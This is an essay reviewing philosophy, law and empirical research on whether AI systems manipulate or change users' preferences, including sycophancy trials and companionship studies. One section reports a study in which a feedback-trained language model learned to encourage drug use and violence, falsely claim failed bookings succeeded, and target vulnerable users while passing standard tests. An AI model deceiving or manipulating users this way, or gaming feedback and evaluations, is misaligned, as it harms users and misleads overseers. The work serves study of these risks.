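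Other philosophers ask whether an influence is manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, reviews several definitions and finds counterexamples to each:

| Manipulation is influence that… | Manipulation the definition misses | Acceptable influence it includes |
|---|---|---|
| is hidden from the person | An estate agent bakes cookies to make a house smell homely, and the buyers know why | Many unnoticed influences on quick, everyday judgements |
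| bypasses the person's reasoning | Peer pressure and charm | Taking a credible person's word for something |
| aims to trick the person into a mistake | Software tests many web designs and automatically adopts a misleading one that nobody intended | |

Under the "indifference" criterion that Klenk prefers, someone manipulates another person if they choose a means of influence because it works, and not because it reveals reasons to that person. The criterion also applies to software, because we can ask what function its outputs serve. Alice's app is manipulative because it shows whatever holds her attention, even if nobody at the company wishes her harm. Maya's teacher is not manipulating her, because the teacher chooses books and leads discussions to show Maya what there is to enjoy in them. The criterion gives the expected answer in both cases, even if Maya never wanted to become a reader.

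However, the criterion also applies to influence that few people would mind. A running app might congratulate Diana on exercising ten days in a row simply because praise keeps people running. And if a recommender is trained only for engagement, it picks an excellent documentary for the same reason it picks clickbait. The criterion is therefore better at identifying worrying training objectives than harmful changes. A system trained only for effect may give users good reasons while that works, but it will stop when something else works better. Klenk treats when manipulation is wrong as a separate question.

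*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers four features that a definition of manipulation might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. On the paper's account, a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it has a mind. This distinguishes an app that systematically shortens Alice's attention span from one that does so by accident.

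All four features are hard to measure. Researchers could test whether an influence is covert by asking users if they noticed it, but users may misunderstand how the system works, and the question may encourage them to say yes.

### Kanwal and Tran's constraints

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas in the constraints they place on how a system may change a person.

The first, bounded influence, compares the user's preferences under a policy π with what they would have been under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

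$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \Delta_\theta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all }t,\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t)\le B$$

Here d measures the distance between the two average preference states at step t, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance allowed at any step, and B is a budget for the whole interaction.

Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but it limits how far the user can be from the baseline at any time. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If B is 0.3 and the system moves someone 0.05 from the baseline, the change uses up the budget in six steps, even if the system has no further effect. Over a long enough interaction, the constraint therefore forbids any lasting change of a fixed size. If the baseline didn't include the teacher, Maya's love of novels would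 violate the constraint.

Comparing averages can also miss influence. Suppose θ runs from 0 for someone who likes only clips to 1 for someone who likes only novels, and Alice would stay at 0.5 without the app. If the app is equally likely to move her to 0 or to 1, her average is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero. A designer could avoid this by comparing the full probability distributions of θ with and without the app, as in the definition of influence for DR-MDPs.

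Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from immediate wants to abstract values:

$$C_0+\gamma C_1+\gamma^2 C_2+\dots+\gamma^T C_T\le\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

Here $C_t$ measures how strongly the layers disagree at step t about what to do, given the person's situation and beliefs. The factor γ can reduce the weight of later conflict, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the total conflict allowed. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works longer hours to support a family but harms family life by being away. A system could help that person find a job that serves both aims.

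But a system can also remove a conflict by destroying one side of it. Suppose $C_t$ is 1 on each evening when Alice wants clips but values reading, and 0 when her wants and values agree. With γ = 1, a hundred evenings of conflict add up to 100. If the app ends her love of reading after twenty evenings, the total is 20. With a limit of 50, the constraint allows the app to do this but not to leave her conflicted for all hundred evenings. It would equally allow the app to help her return to her books after twenty evenings.

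Reflective endorsement requires the person to be reasonably satisfied at the end:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau)=D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here τ is the whole interaction. $D_{\text{refl}}$ is high if the person, judging by their final preferences $\theta_T$, would prefer some readily available alternative over what happened. The limit $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the maximum dissatisfaction allowed.

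### Can a system manufacture endorsement?

If reflective endorsement were the only constraint, a system could satisfy it by changing the user, just as it could under final reward. The constraint can even give the system a reason to do so. Suppose the constraint limits dissatisfaction to 2, and after a year of clips Alice's dissatisfaction would be 5 if she still loved novels and 0 if she didn't. The app would then be allowed to show her a year of clips only if it also ended her love of novels.

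One of the other constraints, epistemic integrity, prevents some of this. It requires that the expected error in each belief that shapes the person's preferences doesn't increase:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1}^{(j)})\big]\le\mathcal{E}(b_t^{(j)})$$

Here $b_t^{(j)}$ is one such belief at step t and $\mathcal{E}$ measures its factual error. The constraint should protect Bob, because conspiracy theories would make his beliefs less accurate, but it doesn't protect Alice, whose tastes can change without any new false belief. It also lets a system benefit from a user's existing errors, as long as the system doesn't make them worse.

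Bounded influence offers Alice more protection. If the app could make her endorse the result only by moving her more than $\delta_{\max}$ from the baseline, it would have to show her fewer clips. But if her dissatisfaction would be 2.1 and the limit is 2, a tiny change in her tastes might bring it within the limit. Inner coherence may even help the app, since it rewards ending the conflict between Alice's wants and her values.

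Kanwal and Tran's last requirement is empowerment under uncertainty. When a system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open, including their ability to develop new preferences. This counts against damaging Alice's concentration, because that would make it harder for her to go back to novels. But the requirement weakens as the system becomes more confident about her preferences, and a system can become more confident by making her more predictable. Kanwal and Tran don't give a formula for this requirement.

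Together, the constraints make false endorsement harder to produce but don't rule it out. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a period instead of only at the end. A period that started early enough would include Alice's objections, but it would also count Maya's early boredom against her teacher. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large any of the limits should be, and they say that choosing the sizes involves value judgements as well as facts.

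### Norms for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not be aligned to preferences. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as tutor or general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

We already judge professionals in this way. A teacher may give Maya new tastes by setting books and discussing them, but not by humiliating her when she is bored. A therapist may help Charlie question his patterns of thought if he has agreed to the aims of the therapy and can end it. Both can meet these standards without a reward function for the person they are helping.

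Role norms are also harder to manipulate than endorsement. The app can't make its conduct acceptable by changing Alice, because the standards don't depend on her approval alone. It would have to influence many of the people who set them, which a very popular app might do.

The proposal gives a clear answer about Maya's teacher, but its answer about Alice's app depends on the app's role. We don't expect an entertainer to protect the audience's love of novels, but we might expect a librarian to notice if a regular reader stopped borrowing them. There are no settled norms for a system that chooses someone's entertainment every evening for a year. People could agree on some, such as a rule that the app must not be trained to maximise viewing time.

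Changes in a person's deepest values are harder to judge. Suppose Alice asks her assistant whether she should adopt a child. Good norms would require the assistant to give accurate information, admit uncertainty and avoid pressure. It could follow all these norms and still affect her decision by mentioning happy parents before unhappy ones. The norms might also require it to leave the decision to her. That would determine how it should behave but not which life would be better for her, which an adviser may not need to know.

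An assistant that has to act can't always leave the question open. When Alice overrides her own instruction to refuse fast food, the assistant must either order the burger or not. A role norm could require it to follow standing instructions for a day and then ask her again. But the people who wrote this norm would have to decide how much an earlier self may bind a later one. Deciding this publicly and for everyone is better than leaving the decision hidden in a reward function, but they would still need reasons for it.

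A role's norms can also be wrong. Psychiatrists once tried to change gay patients' sexual orientation, and the standards of their profession allowed it. To criticise those standards, we need a view about which changes are good for people and who may decide to make them.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

European Union law addresses part of this question. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation and deception by AI among nine prohibited practices, and that ban took effect in February 2025.

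According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban on manipulation applies only if several conditions are all met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also be at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes wording that covers techniques with either "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company can break the rule without aiming to distort behaviour.

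Alice's app would probably be legal. Its clips are neither subliminal nor deceptive, and it is debatable whether choosing them to hold her attention is "purposefully manipulative". Even if it is, losing a taste for novels may not count as significant harm. Bob would have a stronger case if the videos used deceptive techniques and led him to refuse medical treatment he would otherwise have accepted.

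Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argued that the law should cover the manipulation of preferences as well as behaviour. They were commenting on a draft, but the final wording still refers only to behaviour. They pointed out that preferences and behaviour affect each other, and that a system could distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later. For example, an app might spend a year teaching Bob to dislike doctors, and he might refuse treatment two years after deleting it. The ban could in principle cover that refusal, since it includes effects on behaviour. But the delay would make the cause hard to prove, and a regulator might have no harmful decision to cite until Bob fell ill.

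Naming preferences would let regulators act earlier, but it would make the law much broader. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman define a preference as any mental process that makes someone like or dislike something, and almost every product affects some of these processes. They would therefore ban only systems that "purposefully and materially" manipulate or distort preferences, and they identify manipulation by its incentives, intent and covertness. The ban should not cover an AI tutor that openly tries to interest Maya in novels, but it might cover Alice's app if the app systematically shortened her attention span to increase viewing without her knowledge. A regulator would still have to show that Alice's preferences had changed and that they would not have changed in the same way without the app.

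## What is the evidence that AI systems change users' preferences?

Studies cited as evidence that an AI system changed its users' preferences often measure something else. They may show that a system acts to win its users' approval, that users behave differently, that they come to believe or want different things, or that their lives go better or worse.

Each of these can happen without the others. Suppose Alice's assistant praises everything she writes. It has learned to win approval, even if she ignores the praise. If she starts consulting it every day, her behaviour has changed, but perhaps only because her employer now pays for it. If she comes to prefer its advice to her sister's, her preferences have changed, but we still don't know whether the change is good for her.

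### Systems that learn to win approval

The simulated recommender described earlier gained by changing its users' preferences. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for similar behaviour in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved safely in almost all their tests. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the Llama model to produce more of what earned a thumbs up, collected new ratings, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

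Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, it told users that it had booked their tickets. In another task, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Williams and colleagues set up the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which they admit was unrealistic. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. This resembles Bob's case, because the model raised its score by changing the person who was rating it.

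The researchers then simulated a therapy service in which only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details about their character and encouraged their bad habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. When they let a similar model reason in private before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

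Two remedies were only partly effective. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another language model to discard harmful conversations helped more. But in the booking task, the model being trained then stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of booking.

The simulation results show that simple training methods can find and exploit an incentive to influence users. They are not evidence of how real people would react, because the researchers specified the simulated users' reactions.

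Real users also sometimes reward conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for those that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to leave value judgements to the chatbot or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

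Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were still above average when the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted on judgements that weren't their own. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, so the low ratings partly reflect how the cases were selected. Still, the contrast fits Bob's case, since someone who believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to complain about it.

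Training on such ratings could make the problem worse, but developers usually train on a reward model rather than directly on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful replies, generated 32 replies to each, and let the reward model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from didn't change the share of harmful choices much, which suggests that this reward model neither amplified nor corrected the users' tendency.

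Sharma and colleagues can't tell how the same users would have rated a different reply, or what those users did after the conversation. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed.

### Does sycophancy change what people believe?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 widely used models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

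In the most realistic of the paper's three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with people who talked to a non-sycophantic version, those who talked to a sycophantic one rated themselves, on seven-point scales, about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. A preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reported that those who talked to the sycophantic version also rated its replies about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

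Whether you want to apologise depends partly on whether you believe you were in the right, so the experiment probably changed a derived preference. Someone who refuses to apologise after such a conversation may care about her friend as much as before.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with invented conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply agreed with the Reddit community that the person was in the wrong. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that remained impartial. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's point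 of view less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so the results don't contradict each other. But the comparison also mattered in a longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues, where users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than users of one that challenged them, but not more certain than users of the impartial one.

Conversations can also make beliefs more accurate. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which brief exchanges with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average. The effect lasted at least two months, which is good evidence that a chatbot can change firmly held beliefs.

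### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can come to want a chatbot more as they enjoy it less. Something similar happens in addiction, when people keep seeking a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

The researchers identified a pattern in the internal activity of a language model that made it behave more like a friend. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they produced five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults in the UK to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table gives the average difference between the friendlier, "relationship-seeking" versions and the colder, "relationship-avoiding" ones.

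| Measure | What it concerns | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging, first session (0–100) | Liking | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session (0–100) | Liking | +4 |
| How helpful (0–100) | Usefulness | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | Wanting | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | Wanting | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | Welfare | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
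| Social health (standard deviations) | Welfare | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People found the friendly versions more engaging at first, but most of that gap closed as ratings of the friendly versions fell slightly with each session and ratings of the cold ones rose. Meanwhile, people became sadder about conversations ending, by about 2 points a week across all versions and slightly faster for the friendly ones.

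Liking and wanting moved in different directions, but the evidence has limits. At the end of the month, participants still found the friendly versions more engaging than the cold ones. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose access, so it looks like ordinary regret at losing something familiar as much as growing dependence.

Kirk and colleagues also classified individual participants and found that about 23 per cent came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. This figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would show this combination if the two trends were unrelated random noise. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a friendly version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the combination. When friendly conversations about personal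 matters were compared with cold ones about politics, there was one more such person for every 11.

The best evidence of a changed preference is the intention to seek AI companionship, because the researchers asked about it before and after the month and compared randomly assigned groups. The month of use had the largest effect on this intention for moderately friendly versions, and people reacted against the friendliest one. Among a separate set of people who had only one conversation, the friendly versions had no detectable effect on this intention a month later. A month with a friendly version also made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious.

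These changes brought no measurable benefit. The range for emotional health in the table rules out all but very small average effects. People who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations took the place of something more useful rather than doing direct harm.

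### Turning to AI for advice

People often act on what chatbots tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was 60 per cent even for serious problems and high-stakes advice. But the paper reports no lasting effect on well-being compared with casual conversation.

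The trial measured welfare and self-reported behaviour. People can follow advice without changing their preferences, since the advice may just offer a better way to get what they already wanted.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured something closer to a preference. For three weeks, 1,364 people in the United States discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, an impartial or a challenging chatbot, or used none. Each week, the chatbot users said how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They generally favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for users of the sycophantic chatbot than for users of the impartial one, a small effect of about 0.19 standard deviations.

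Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for users of the impartial one. They spent as much time with other people, felt equally understood by them, and were no less humble about their own opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated. They compared satisfaction between chatbots, so the finding also doesn't establish that the sycophantic version made anyone less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot.

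In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say it understood them best. Letting users pick their own chatbot would therefore not remove sycophancy.

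*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised chatbots on 992 people over five days. One version used earlier conversations, another used answers from a questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed. Personalisation did not affect this increase, how much people regretted sharing information, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted.

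Akbulut and colleagues found that after the five days, users of the memory version and the version without personal information were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, while users of the questionnaire version were not. The questionnaire version differed from the version without personal information by about 0.29 standard deviations for experts, but a similar difference for friends was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so is less likely to replace a person. This explanation is possible, but the trial didn't test it.

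People in all three groups also became more accepting of chatbots as friends and confidants. Because everyone used a chatbot, we can't tell how much of this the chatbots caused. The conversations were about topics like setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. Thinking about these for five days could make someone warier of asking friends for help, whatever the chatbot said.

### Benchmarks and a simulated society

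Trials with people are slow, so researchers also test models directly. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, used 3,000 requests from simulated users to score 25 models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Another language model marked each reply out of 10, deducting points for each fault. In one example, a student asked for help with a statistics problem but didn't want the answer. A reply that asked guiding questions got 10, and one that simply explained the answer got 0.

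The value manipulation test is the most relevant here. A simulated user cares about something very unusual, such as palindromes, and has to choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. The model scores well if it accepts the user's value instead of steering the user towards the money. Anthropic's models scored best across the six behaviours combined but worst on this test.

These scores measure what a model does in one reply. They don't show whether a real person would give up her love of palindromes, or whether the same model would change her tastes over a year. A benchmark can also miss a problem that affects only some users, as the standard tests did when Williams and colleagues' model targeted 2 per cent of users.

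Tomašev and colleagues instead ask what would happen if everyone had an assistant that influenced their values. As before, at each step the assistant's record of its user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values, and the assistant pulls those values a fraction α of the way back towards its record. Users also learn from experience, which moves their values a fraction w of the way towards those that work best in current social conditions. Users' values also vary at random, and users influence one another's values.

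We can see the main result without a computer if we ignore the random variation and the influence of other people. Let E be the values that work best, V the user's values and v the amount by which E shifts at each step. Once everything moves at the same steady speed, the record trails the user by v/λ, and the user trails the conditions by

$$E-V=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

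Suppose v is 0.01 and w is 0.1. Without an assistant, the user is always 0.1 behind. An assistant with α at 0.2 and λ at 0.1 triples the gap to 0.3. If the assistant updates its record faster, with λ at 0.5, the gap is only 0.14. An assistant therefore holds its user back most when it closely follows an outdated record.

The user may have no reason to notice. In the simulation, people use an assistant more when its record matches their values, whether or not those values suit current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", because the user's values and the assistant's record can both fall behind current conditions while use stays high.

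The model assumes that assistants change people's values, so it isn't evidence that they do. The size of α isn't based on observations of users. The model also assumes that conditions determine which values work best. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a change in society can be morally necessary, and then the user who lags behind may be right.

### What a convincing study would need

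Three of the trials come closest to measuring a change in preferences over time, but each leaves a gap.

| Trial | Length | Preference or attitude | Same question before and after? | Comparison without a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Intention to seek AI companionship | Yes | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Chatbot or close others as adviser | No, the first survey asked about chatbots in general | Not for this question |
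| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Comfort asking AI and people for advice | Yes | No |

People who don't use the system provide the inaction baseline. Suppose Alice and people like her rate their love of novels at 8 out of 10 in January and at 5 in December, after a year with the video app. If similar people without the app went from 8 to 6, the app accounts for only 1 point of the 3-point fall. Comparing two chatbots doesn't provide this baseline. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly versions may have increased people's wish for AI companionship, the cold ones may have reduced it, or both.

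Asking people what they prefer can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when its description gave the survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. In others, people's preferences depended on whether they were asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Someone who is asked every week whether she would rather consult a chatbot or her sister may start to see the two as alternatives. The comparison group in a chatbot trial should therefore answer the same questions as often as the chatbot users do, but in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys.

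People may also use a rating scale differently over time. A choice that requires giving something up is harder to explain this way. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44 per cent did. On average, this choice did not differ significantly between the friendly and cold versions, although people had reported more sadness with the friendly ones.

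In a 2018 experiment, the economist Hunt Allcott and others paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These people reported slightly higher well-being than those who kept their accounts, and they used Facebook less even after the experiment ended. The design can't separate the effect of the recommendation algorithm from that of everything else on Facebook. A similar trial could test the effect of using a chatbot by paying people to stop.

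To judge whether a change is good for users, researchers also need a measure of welfare independent of the score the system learned to raise. A company that judged Bob's app by his ratings would conclude that his conversion was good for him. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) instead considers loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Anderson and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe what happens after a conversation and delayed outcomes are hard to turn into a training signal. A company may therefore keep training on approval even if it accepts that approval is a poor measure of welfare.

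Studies of welfare need a comparison group as much as studies of preferences do. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of a well-being chatbot for students. The trial was designed to distinguish raising well-being from preventing a decline. If students usually become less happy during term, a chatbot that keeps their well-being steady has helped them, even though surveys before and after would show no change.

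An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot makes 2 per cent of its users worse off by one standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the range that Kirk and colleagues found for emotional health. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of users who lost sleep and contact with reality over days or weeks of intense conversation. Such reports can't establish how common these cases are or what caused them, but a trial of two thousand ordinary adults could easily miss them.

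The preferences in the table all concern whom or what people turn to for company and advice. To find out whether an app had changed Alice's taste for novels, researchers would have to track her interest in things outside the app for more than a month. They could also ask her at the start which changes in herself she would welcome. If she later preferred clips and said she was happy with them, they could compare that with her earlier answer.
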